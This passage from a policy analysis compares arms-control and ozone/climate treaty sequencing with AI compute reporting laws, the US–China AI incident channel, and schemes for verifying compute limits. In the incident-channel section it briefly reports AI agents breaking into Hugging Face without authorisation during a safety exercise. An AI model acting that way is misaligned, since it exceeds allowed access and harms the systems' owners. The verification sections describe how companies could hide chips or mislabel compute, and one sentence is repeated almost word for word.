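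Kydd's argument and the managerial view therefore imply different first steps. Chayes and Chayes would keep the initial duty light so that many states join and learn how to meet it. But a light duty reveals little about states' intentions, and a duty heavy enough to reveal them would keep many states out.

### How long arms control agreements last

In her University of California, Berkeley, dissertation, *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control*, Nelson (2013) looked for the features that make arms control agreements durable. The dissertation covers successful and failed negotiations between 1945 and 2010 (43 cases according to the abstract, 42 according to the table of contents). Nelson and her assistants coded features of each negotiation and any resulting agreement, and she used the data to study which talks succeeded and which agreements lasted. She also studied four negotiations in detail.

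Nelson contrasts narrow, modest, short agreements, which reduce negotiators' immediate risk, with agreements that include many kinds of terms to deal with different sources of uncertainty over a longer period. She finds that modest agreements are quicker and easier to reach, but that agreements last longer when they combine a wide range of terms, including confidence-building measures such as notifications and inspections. This finding favours treaties that combine ceilings with reporting duties over treaties with either alone. She didn't test whether it is better to start with notification or with limits.

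Nelson also says the Vienna troop talks failed because of a lack of high-level interest, a weak sense of threat and proposals that would not have countered that threat. If she is right, exchanging accurate data earlier would probably not have saved the talks.

Selection is a serious problem for the main finding. States with good relations are more likely to agree to many kinds of provisions, and their agreements are more likely to last whatever the provisions are. The sample is also small. Suppose 14 of 20 broad agreements survived for a set period, against 9 of 20 narrow ones. The gap would be 25 percentage points, but the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 30 points either way, so the true difference could be zero.

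Individual cases give mixed evidence. Nelson treats SALT I as an example of poor durability, but its parties meant it to last only five years, until they could replace it. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, has only five articles and is still in force. States can comply by not testing there, and others can easily detect a violation. Nelson also praises the treaty on conventional forces in Europe for its intrusive checks, though Russia had already suspended its participation when she wrote. A treaty's long life does not prove compliance, since the Biological Weapons Convention stayed in force despite a huge secret Soviet weapons programme.

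### Ozone and climate

Environmental diplomats have often begun with a general convention and added limits in a later protocol. They did this for the ozone layer and for the climate, with very different results.

| | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| First agreement | 1985: cooperate in research and exchange information | 1992: report emissions, with a non-binding aim for industrial countries to return to 1990 levels by 2000 |
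| First binding limits | 1987: halve the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) from 1986 levels by 2000 | 1997: industrial countries cut emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels, on average, over 2008–2012 |
| Next round | 1990: end the use of CFCs by 2000 | 2012: new targets for 2013–2020, which fewer countries accepted |

Chayes and Chayes present the ozone agreements as a successful example of starting small. The 1985 convention created a forum where governments could act quickly once the science became clearer. But the convention provided only some of the momentum. British scientists reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica two months after governments signed it, and chemical companies were developing substitutes for CFCs.

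The convention was also a weak example of reporting first, because governments had to report their annual use of CFCs only under the 1987 protocol, which also set the limits. The climate convention had much stronger reporting, with industrial countries filing detailed emissions inventories that international experts reviewed. Climate diplomacy still fell short of strong limits, which suggests that good reporting is not enough to produce them.

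Downs and colleagues consider the Montreal Protocol shallow. They cite research that found it mostly recorded cuts polluters were already prepared to make, and they note that most of the reductions came before ratification. That is a fair criticism of the first limit, but they published it in 1996, before developing countries had to start making cuts. Governments have since ended almost all production of CFCs. The easy first limit led to a much harder one, as the managerial view predicts. The protocol also had an enforcement measure, a ban on trading CFCs with countries that stayed outside, and from 1990 richer members paid poorer ones to switch.

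The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had weaker incentives. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall, plus 30 per cent, in the next period, but it could avoid the penalty by leaving or by refusing a new target. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011. The countries that kept their targets generally met them, some by buying allowances from others. Russia and much of Eastern Europe met theirs easily because their industries had collapsed in the early 1990s. The protocol was a success if judged by compliance alone, but global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

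Much of the difference comes from the substances themselves. A small number of companies made CFCs and could sell replacements, whereas almost every part of the economy used fossil fuels in the 1990s. No order of steps would have made climate change as easy to address as ozone depletion.

The first climate agreement also made the later limits harder to negotiate. The 1992 convention divided countries into groups and gave the industrial ones the main responsibility for acting first. Negotiators kept that division in the 1997 protocol, so China and India received no targets. In July that year the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that required cuts from the United States but set no commitments for developing countries over the same period. China became the largest emitter about nine years later and still had no target. Governments could accept the division easily in 1992 because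 no binding limits depended on it, but by 1997 the countries it exempted had a strong reason to defend it.

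## Which AI reporting duties exist, and have any led to limits?

The American government began collecting reports on the largest AI training runs in early 2024, and the European Union, California and New York have since passed reporting laws. All four use training compute to decide which developers must report, but none limits how much compute they can use. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, though they have not said publicly which incidents qualify.

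### What developers have to report

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the government if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. They also had to report how they protected the finished model from theft and what their safety tests had found.

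The order also covered hardware. Anyone who acquired a cluster in one data centre that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second had to report its location and total computing power. That threshold equals about 50,000 H100 chips at their peak rate for eight-bit arithmetic. Running at half speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 23 days.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make these reporting requirements quarterly. A company would have to report if it had crossed either threshold or planned to within six months, and would then have 30 days to answer detailed questions. The department thought no more than 15 companies were above the thresholds. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the rule never took effect.

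The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ FLOP. A model above it counts as posing a "systemic risk" unless the developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. The developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. No developer has to tell California that a training run has crossed the threshold. The public learns about a new model from a report the developer must publish when releasing it.

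New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law, but it still gives developers much less time to report an incident. An Illinois bill, SB 315, covers the same subject.

| Rule | Threshold | Main report and deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order and draft rule (revoked) | 10²⁶ operations, or a cluster above 10²⁰ a second | Current and planned activity, every quarter | Commerce Department | $10,000 fine and a year in prison |
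| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice within two weeks | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Serious incidents within 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

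China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. The rules set no compute threshold.

Only the American order required companies to declare their hardware. The other rules require notices about particular models and incidents, which do not provide a baseline of each company's hardware. A government that collected every notice under the European and state laws would still not know how many AI chips a company owns or where it keeps them.

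### Can notice come before training?

The AI Act requires a developer to give notice within two weeks after its model meets the threshold, or after the developer knows that it will. The second condition could bring the notice forward by months, depending on when a developer can be said to know.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the European Commission's research centre, propose that developers give notice when they commit resources to pre-training. A developer can estimate the total by then in either of two ways. The first uses the size of the model. A standard approximation multiplies the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, and then by six. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, this gives:

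**6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP**

The second method uses the hardware. Suppose a developer reserves 10,000 chips that each average 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 40 per cent of an H100's peak in sixteen-bit arithmetic. They would reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days. A developer that reserves them for a two-month run therefore knows before it starts that the run will cross the threshold.

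The answer is less clear when a model crosses the threshold later. A developer might plan a pre-training run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which needs no notice, and decide after seeing the results to use another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for further training. That brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which the developer didn't know at the start. Erben and colleagues warn that such cases are becoming more common, because developers update their models often and use some models to generate training data for others. They ask for a clearer definition of how certain a developer must be that a model will cross the threshold before it has to report.

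The two-week period is also long compared with some training runs. With 100,000 of the same chips, a developer would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in three days. The Act requires developers to report "without delay", but a developer that took the full two weeks could cross the threshold before sending its notice. If the period began when the developer reserved its chips, the Commission would usually receive the notice before training started, since developers rarely find 100,000 free chips at a few days' notice. The American draft rule would have given even earlier warning by requiring developers to report plans six months ahead.

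### Who can stop a model

Advance notice is more useful if the recipient can act on it. The European Commission has the strongest powers of the four Western regulators. If an evaluation raises serious concerns about a model, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, and it can restrict the model's sale or withdraw the model from the European market. These powers date only from August 2026, so they have almost no track record. The AI Act lists no power to halt a training run.

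Chinese regulators can in effect hold back a public service by not approving its registration. California and New York can seek fines when a developer breaks the reporting rules, but neither law lets officials block a model because of what a report contains. Biden's order didn't give the Commerce Department that power either.

Legislators in California and New York had tried to go further than reporting. California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and would have required them, before they began training a model, to be able to shut it down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which requires reporting but does not include those restrictions. The New York legislature passed a similar ban on risky releases in 2025, but the governor negotiated amendments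 that removed it before the bill's reporting duties became law.

That doesn't show that reporting makes limits less likely. Without the weaker laws, the two states might have had no rules at all, and they have had little time to build on those laws. European governments took 17 years to get from voluntary notice of military exercises to limits on them. But there is no sign so far in the American record that a reporting duty has created pressure for a cap.

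A reporting threshold may not convert easily into a cap. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and updating the thresholds as the technology changes. Such a threshold has to rise as companies spend more on training, whereas a cap meant to hold back dangerous capabilities would have to fall as algorithms improve.

The existing thresholds are also too high to help enforce the strictest proposals. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American ones. A training run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would break that limit without triggering a notice under any of the four rules.

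### What the revocation shows

Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months. Congress had not voted for it, so his successor could end it with a signature. If the Commerce Department had completed its quarterly reporting rule, the new administration would probably have needed a formal procedure to repeal it, but that would have delayed the repeal by months rather than years.

State laws have proved harder to remove. A president cannot repeal a state statute, so in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which is a slower method. The contrast suggests that a reporting duty meant to survive a change of government should be set by statute.

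The order also had no foreign partner, so when the United States stopped collecting reports, no other government stopped sending reports in return. A treaty would have given the United States something to lose by stopping, but it would not have guaranteed that the reports continued, as Russia's suspension of New START showed.

One revocation is too little evidence to tell how long reporting usually lasts without a statute or treaty. Trump objected to Biden's AI policy as a whole, and there is no sign that the reports had failed. But the gap in reporting matters for any later limit, because companies buy chips so quickly that a list of clusters from 2024 would be a poor baseline two years later, even if the government had kept it.

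### The US–China agreement of September 2026

The same administration has since agreed to a form of reporting with China. The two countries held an AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry called it their first under the trade consultation mechanism. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site UDN. Later that month, Xi Jinping visited Washington, and both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for incidents.

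*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the U.S. and Chinese statements, which are nearly identical. Both promise an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House expected the next exchange "by" November 2026, while the Chinese State Council expected it "in" November. The White House also used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and claimed that both sides had agreed to the term, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). But the Chinese text uses "AI", as does the announcement in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

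If the two governments ever write rules, the name could affect which incidents those rules cover. An "AI incident" could include a failure in a simple chatbot, while "superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, which would exclude almost every existing system.

The leaders' remarks differed more than the texts. Xi said the two countries should compete and cooperate instead of guarding against each other, according to the Xinhua account in Yicai's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026). Trump told reporters that the United States led by at least a year and was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes him as saying of sharing technology, "I'm not looking to open it up." A leader who thinks he is ahead has little reason to disclose what his country's companies are doing, and an incident channel requires much less disclosure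 than that.

### What happened in November

Bessent gave a fuller account on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) also reports his warning that neither country should have illusions about their differences.

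Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI at a press briefing but did not describe them or give a timetable (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). He had told NBC that both leaders favoured at least minimal restrictions, but when the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that they had not discussed definitions (張, *特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, 2026).

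China's account was more general, saying that the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's account mentioned no specific limits on military systems. The same article notes that Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 to leave decisions on using nuclear weapons to people, so even Bessent's version extended an older promise. In late November, neither government had explained how the new military understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

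The promised exchange between officials was separate from the summit. UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed a session for 27 November, but it is unclear whether it took place or what it produced.

On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. This limit on computing power applied only to China and did not result from a reporting agreement. The United States accepted no restriction on its own computing power in return.

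### What the channel still lacks

The two governments have not said what would trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told Voice of America that one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Hundreds of agents built on OpenAI's models had already done this within the United States, breaking into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

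These suggestions imply very different thresholds. Officials might exchange warnings regularly under Triolo's, but the channel might go unused for years under Chan's. In that case, neither side could tell whether nothing had happened or the other side had chosen not to report.

The governments would also have to learn about incidents, and Triolo says that each first needs a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious ones. Only then, he says, can the two agree on a threshold for telling each other. The United States is still far from having such a system, as California's law shows. A developer may have 15 days to report, and its report goes to a state office, which may pass it to the federal government but doesn't have to. The law's definition of an incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so an AI agent's break-in to a Chinese company's network could easily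 fall outside it if nobody was hurt.

Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. If an AI agent attacked a hospital, a rule like this would cover the hospital more reliably than the company that built the agent. That company might be the only party that knows an AI agent was responsible, so officials who hear only from the hospital may not learn that they have an AI incident to pass on.

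EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that no public statement specifies who would staff the warning channel or what would follow an alert. Triolo suggests using technical staff in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. He thinks the channel could stay useful when relations are tense if both sides protect the sensitive information they exchange. A useful warning might have to describe how an agent got past a company's defences, which would help anyone trying to repeat the attack.

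In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any unauthorised or unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation. SALT I set limits eight months later, but the two governments had been negotiating them since 1969, so the accident agreement was a by-product of those talks. The United States and China have no comparable talks on limiting computing power.

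The new channel also depends on the two leaders. No treaty backs it, and either government could abandon it as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* quotes Trump telling Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things".

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. Other experts told VOA that the two sides could begin by exchanging information about recent incidents and their safety practices. That would be easy, especially for incidents that companies have already made public. By Kydd's reasoning, though, repeating public information reveals little about whether a government would report an incident nobody else had noticed.

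## Can reports of computing power be checked well enough to support a limit?

The United States and China can warn each other about an AI accident without knowing how many chips the other has. They would need that number to enforce a limit on computing power, and none of the reporting rules in force provides it. Owners would have to declare their chips and what they use them for, and inspectors would have to check both. Counting the chips at a declared site is fairly easy. Showing what those chips are doing is harder, and finding chips that nobody declared is harder still.

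### Three tasks for inspectors

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any collection of chips large enough to break an agreement must be controlled. They divide the work into three tasks that depend on different information.

| Task | What inspectors have to establish | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor declared chips | No monitored facility breaks the rules | Owners' declarations of what the chips are doing, checked on site |
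| Track new chips | Every new chip goes into a monitored facility | Records and inspections at chip factories and packaging plants |
| Find hidden chips | No facility large enough to break the rules is unknown | Owners' declarations at the start, then satellites, sales records, intelligence and whistleblowers |

Koopmanschap and Barten would monitor declared chips by gathering them all in supervised facilities. Inspectors would have continuing physical access, cameras and sensors would record activity, and a verifier would rerun some declared computations to check the declared results. If doubts remained, the operator could cut the power. This is a reliable last resort because inspectors can see that a chip is off without understanding its computations. But an owner who wants to keep serving customers needs a check that distinguishes permitted work from forbidden work.

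Tracking new chips depends less on buyers' honesty than relying on their reports does. Few plants can make advanced chips, so inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to the data centre, and governments could halt production if the tracking failed.

Hidden chips are the main problem when a state enters an agreement, because millions of chips are already in use by then. Declarations would bring most of them under monitoring, and inspectors would have to search for the rest. If tracking of new chips works from then on, nobody can add to the hidden stock, so the search has to succeed only once. If the search fails, the agreement covers only the chips that states chose to declare.

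Researchers have written less about finding hidden chips than about monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and listed 15 kinds of measure for facilities already under control, 11 for tracking new chips and 8 for finding hidden ones. Two of the proposals include no means of finding hidden chips.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. They expect covert sites to be hard to detect and note that developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. Their approach still needs a complete initial count of chips, and inspectors would depend on sales records and buyers' declarations to count those already sold.

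### The 4.5 million untraced chips

Public estimates show how incomplete a first count might be. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining roughly 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers, whom Epoch AI treats as a single group, and 3.36 million to other owners.

Suppose an agreement required a 10 per cent cut in the world total, or about 2 million chips. More than twice that many are untraced. If owners declared only the 15.7 million traced chips and shut down 2 million of them, inspectors could confirm that 13.7 million were still running, but the true figure could be as high as 18.2 million, which is more than the owners first declared.

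If owners declared only the traced chips and shut down 2 million of them, inspectors could confirm that 13.7 million were still running, but the true number could be as high as 18.2 million.

However, untraced chips are not necessarily hidden. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses "Other" for every customer outside the largest cloud companies, the leading AI developers and China, so the category includes ordinary firms that nobody has tried to identify. Epoch AI also counts most chips when the manufacturer delivers them, often to a company that assembles servers, so some may not yet be running. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder and leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. A 10 per cent cut would remove about twice that many. A limit could then be checked, but only with an error of about 5 per cent of the world's stock.

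The estimates can also be wrong about chips that seem to be accounted for. Epoch AI's figure for China leaves out smuggled chips and assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, regardless of who uses them. Inspectors need to know where chips are, but the figure records who owns them. Epoch AI's separate catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips, or some 3 million.

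The 20.2 million figure may be in H100-equivalents rather than chips. Koopmanschap and Barten write of chips, but Epoch AI usually reports capacity in H100-equivalents, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives a world total of more than 15 million of these in January 2026. The proportions above would still hold, but negotiators would have to agree on the unit before anyone counted chips in a building.

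### Why smaller facilities are harder to find

Satellites can find large data centres mainly because of their cooling equipment. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and gives off nearly all of it as heat. It needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, which look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. A facility a tenth of that size uses cooling equipment like that of hospitals and hotels. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre container.

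Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts. They rely on a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every facility in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better than one program working from public images, but the test didn't involve owners who were trying to hide their facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could completely rule out a deliberately hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

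Electricity records have a similar weakness. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough that inspectors could plausibly check them one by one. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 megawatts, and those near that size are hard to identify from their electricity demand because many ordinary businesses have similar demand.

How much this matters depends on the limit. The table assumes, as before, that each H100-equivalent performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

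| Facility size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 4 months | 3 years | 320 years |

Four of the eight proposals set a ceiling on training compute. Two set it at 10²⁷ FLOP, one at 10²⁵, and Scher and colleagues' draft treaty at 10²⁴. Under the highest ceiling, a single facility small enough to escape satellite detection would need more than three years to exceed the limit, so satellites would be a useful check. Under the lowest, a facility with a tenth of the smallest capacity that satellites can reliably detect could exceed the limit in under two weeks.

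Postponing a limit makes facilities harder to find, because algorithms keep improving. If these improvements continued to have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, a facility of 625 H100-equivalents could after three years do the work that now takes 10,000. The parties would then have to set the ceiling 16 times lower to cover the same capability. Satellites can usually find a facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they would probably miss one of 625. Newer chips also do more arithmetic per watt, so the same computing power would need less cooling.

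The number of chips to search for also depends on how many new chips go untracked during the delay. Suppose the world's stock doubled in that time. If the untraced share stayed the same, the number of untraced chips would grow from 4.5 million to 9 million. If inspectors had tracked every new chip from the beginning, it would still be 4.5 million at most. Early tracking at the factories can therefore keep the search from growing, but each hidden chip would still become more useful as algorithms improve.

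### How a compute disclosure would work

A state could also limit what companies do with their chips instead of how many they own. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), Dean and Larsen of the AI Futures Project propose checking this by having each AI company regularly publish how it divides its computing power and let an independent auditor check the figures. They call this verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD).

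The company starts by logging every job that runs on its chips. Each entry gives the type of chip, the hours used and who started the job. Entries for research jobs must also record the code and data, and entries for customer requests must record which model was used and how much text it processed. The log also shows whether the company will use the results to train other models.

Next, the company converts the hours into a common unit and sorts the jobs by purpose. The main distinction is between *capabilities* work, which makes AI models more capable, and everything else. Capabilities work includes training a stronger model, running an experiment that improves an algorithm, and any project that helps with both safety and capabilities. AI systems and human reviewers would do the sorting together. The company would separately estimate how many chips were idle.

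The company then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. Dean and Larsen give invented examples of a company before and after a slowdown:

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities work, including customer use that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
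| Systems that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Each report would also describe about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category. The company would pick these at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the computing power it used. If 1 per cent of the power reported outside the capabilities category really went to capabilities work, one report would have about a 26 per cent chance of including such work. A year of fortnightly reports would almost certainly include some, though readers would still have to recognise it from a short description.

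In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says the auditor must check that the company used the computing power in the log as it claims, and that it has no computing power outside the log. These checks correspond to the correctness and completeness of a nuclear declaration. Random samples help only with correctness.

The completeness of reports may be easier to check for some companies than others. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, as Epoch AI notes, so an auditor could compare their logs with the cloud companies' records. The UN arms register allows a similar comparison between exporters' and importers' reports. Google owns its chips and divides them among its AI laboratory, its other products and its cloud customers, so an auditor would have no seller's record of how much the laboratory used. Outside estimates could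 help a little. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much computing power five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers.

Even honest companies will disagree about what counts as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen concede that they can't define it crisply and that there are many borderline cases. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), which covers the related problem of measuring a model's development cost, also treats deciding which activities to count as a central difficulty. It warns that a standard should be hard to manipulate but shouldn't discourage responsible risk management. A company would have a reason to run fewer safety tests if every test counted against its allowance, but a broad exemption for safety would tempt it to label other work as safety.

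### What a 6 per cent error does to a 15 per cent cap

Dean and Larsen do not think the four basic steps are robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company that only has to publish its allocation gains little by misreporting it. Once a cap restricts its most valuable research, the company has much more reason to leave computing power out of the log or put work in the wrong category. A low error rate during a trial period would therefore be weak evidence that the rate would stay low under a cap.

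They argue that stronger auditing could reduce the error to about 6 per cent, even under significant pressure. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest a 15 per cent cap on capabilities work from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would cause a one-year delay in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. They say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

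Their summary of the auditing plan doesn't specify what the 6 per cent is a percentage of, and the difference is large.

| Meaning of "6 per cent" | Highest true share when a company reports 15% | Excess over the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 per cent of the reported share | 15.9% | 6% |
| 6 percentage points of all computing power | 21% | 40% |

Percentage points seem the more likely meaning, because the amount a company can hide or mislabel depends more on its total computing power than on the share it admits to using for capabilities. On that reading, to be sure that the true share was at most 15 per cent, a regulator would have to require companies to report 9 per cent or less. Honest companies would then lose two-fifths of their allowance because others might be dishonest.

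A large cut would still be visible despite this error. A company that went from 66 per cent to a true share of 21 per cent would have reduced its capabilities work by about two-thirds. This would still cause some delay, though presumably less than the estimated year. A modest cap would be harder to verify. If a company had to go from 66 per cent to 60, an error of 6 points could hide that it had changed nothing.

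A disclosure with this error could not be used to enforce a ban on individual training runs, because an auditor could accept the company's overall allocation and still miss a very large run. If a company uses a million H100-equivalents, 6 per cent of them could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 30 days. That is more than California's reporting threshold and 160 times the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

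To check a training limit, inspectors need tighter accounting. Scher and Thiergart describe a data centre that accounts for enough of its chip-hours to show that too few remain for a violation. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 2.8 million of them, so inspectors could rule it out for that month by verifying just over 61 per cent. To rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to verify more than 96 per cent. They would also need to add up the unverified hours across months and facilities, because a developer could continue a run later or elsewhere.

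Another weakness of a percentage cap is that it allows more capabilities work as a company's total computing power grows. A company that now devotes 66 per cent of a million H100-equivalents to capabilities work uses 660,000. Under a 15 per cent cap it could use only 150,000, but if its total grew to 4.4 million, it could use 660,000 again without breaking the rule. Lifland argues that verifiers need an inventory of a company's chips as well as a record of how it allocates them. A government could also use this inventory to adjust the percentage as the company bought chips.

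Dean and Larsen recommend that companies publish the reports in documents where a false statement has legal consequences, at first the safety frameworks California requires and later financial disclosures. They expect chief executives and boards would then check their staff more carefully. This is plausible, but it works only in countries where courts or regulators would punish a company for lying. It would do little to reassure the United States or China about a company in the other country if that company's government approved of the lie.

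### How soon could inspectors be ready?

Three major studies of AI verification agree that some methods are available now, but they measure readiness in different ways.

| Study | Available now or with little preparation | Needs more work | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence | Security features in chips, and devices that monitor chips from outside | Depends on progress in research |
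| Harack and colleagues | Agreements to pool resources | Rules on what data centres compute | Verifiable after five years of serious effort |
| Scher and Thiergart | Inspectors who visit data centres, count chips and install cameras | Most other methods | Years, though one device might take under two |

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. They expect states could evade the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. The methods that rely on people need little new technology, but their effectiveness is uncertain. A whistleblower programme, for example, works only if someone who knows about a violation is willing to report it.

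*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, judges that rules on data-centre computations are not verifiable today but could be after five years of serious work. States would need to install special monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides trusted, where they could check computations without revealing them. The study deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, including rapid algorithmic progress, efficient training across many sites and military use of the same chips. A limit that exempted military facilities might be verifiable sooner, but it would leave an obvious gap.

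The United Nations brief on verification is more optimistic, listing the amount and allocation of computing power among the things that verifiers can check today or in the near future. It disagrees with Harack and colleagues less than it appears to. Inspectors can already count chips if the host lets them in, and a company can report how it uses them. But neither can yet prove to a suspicious rival that the report of use is accurate without revealing the company's models and data.

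Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often make up for missing technology. If one government lets another's inspectors stay in its data centres, inspections can begin before the monitoring devices are ready. But Coe and Vaynman's work suggests that a government may refuse, because the same access could expose military work or valuable models. Better technology would let the host reveal less.

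*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that devices record the data passing between an AI developer's servers, and that a separate, secure computing environment use the records to produce a report in a format both sides have agreed on in advance. The inspectors rely on that environment to report accurately, and the developer relies on it to reveal nothing else. Several systems repeat the calculations and compare the results, so neither side has to trust the other's digital equipment. Such a system could make disclosures between rival states more credible, but only for servers the inspectors know about.

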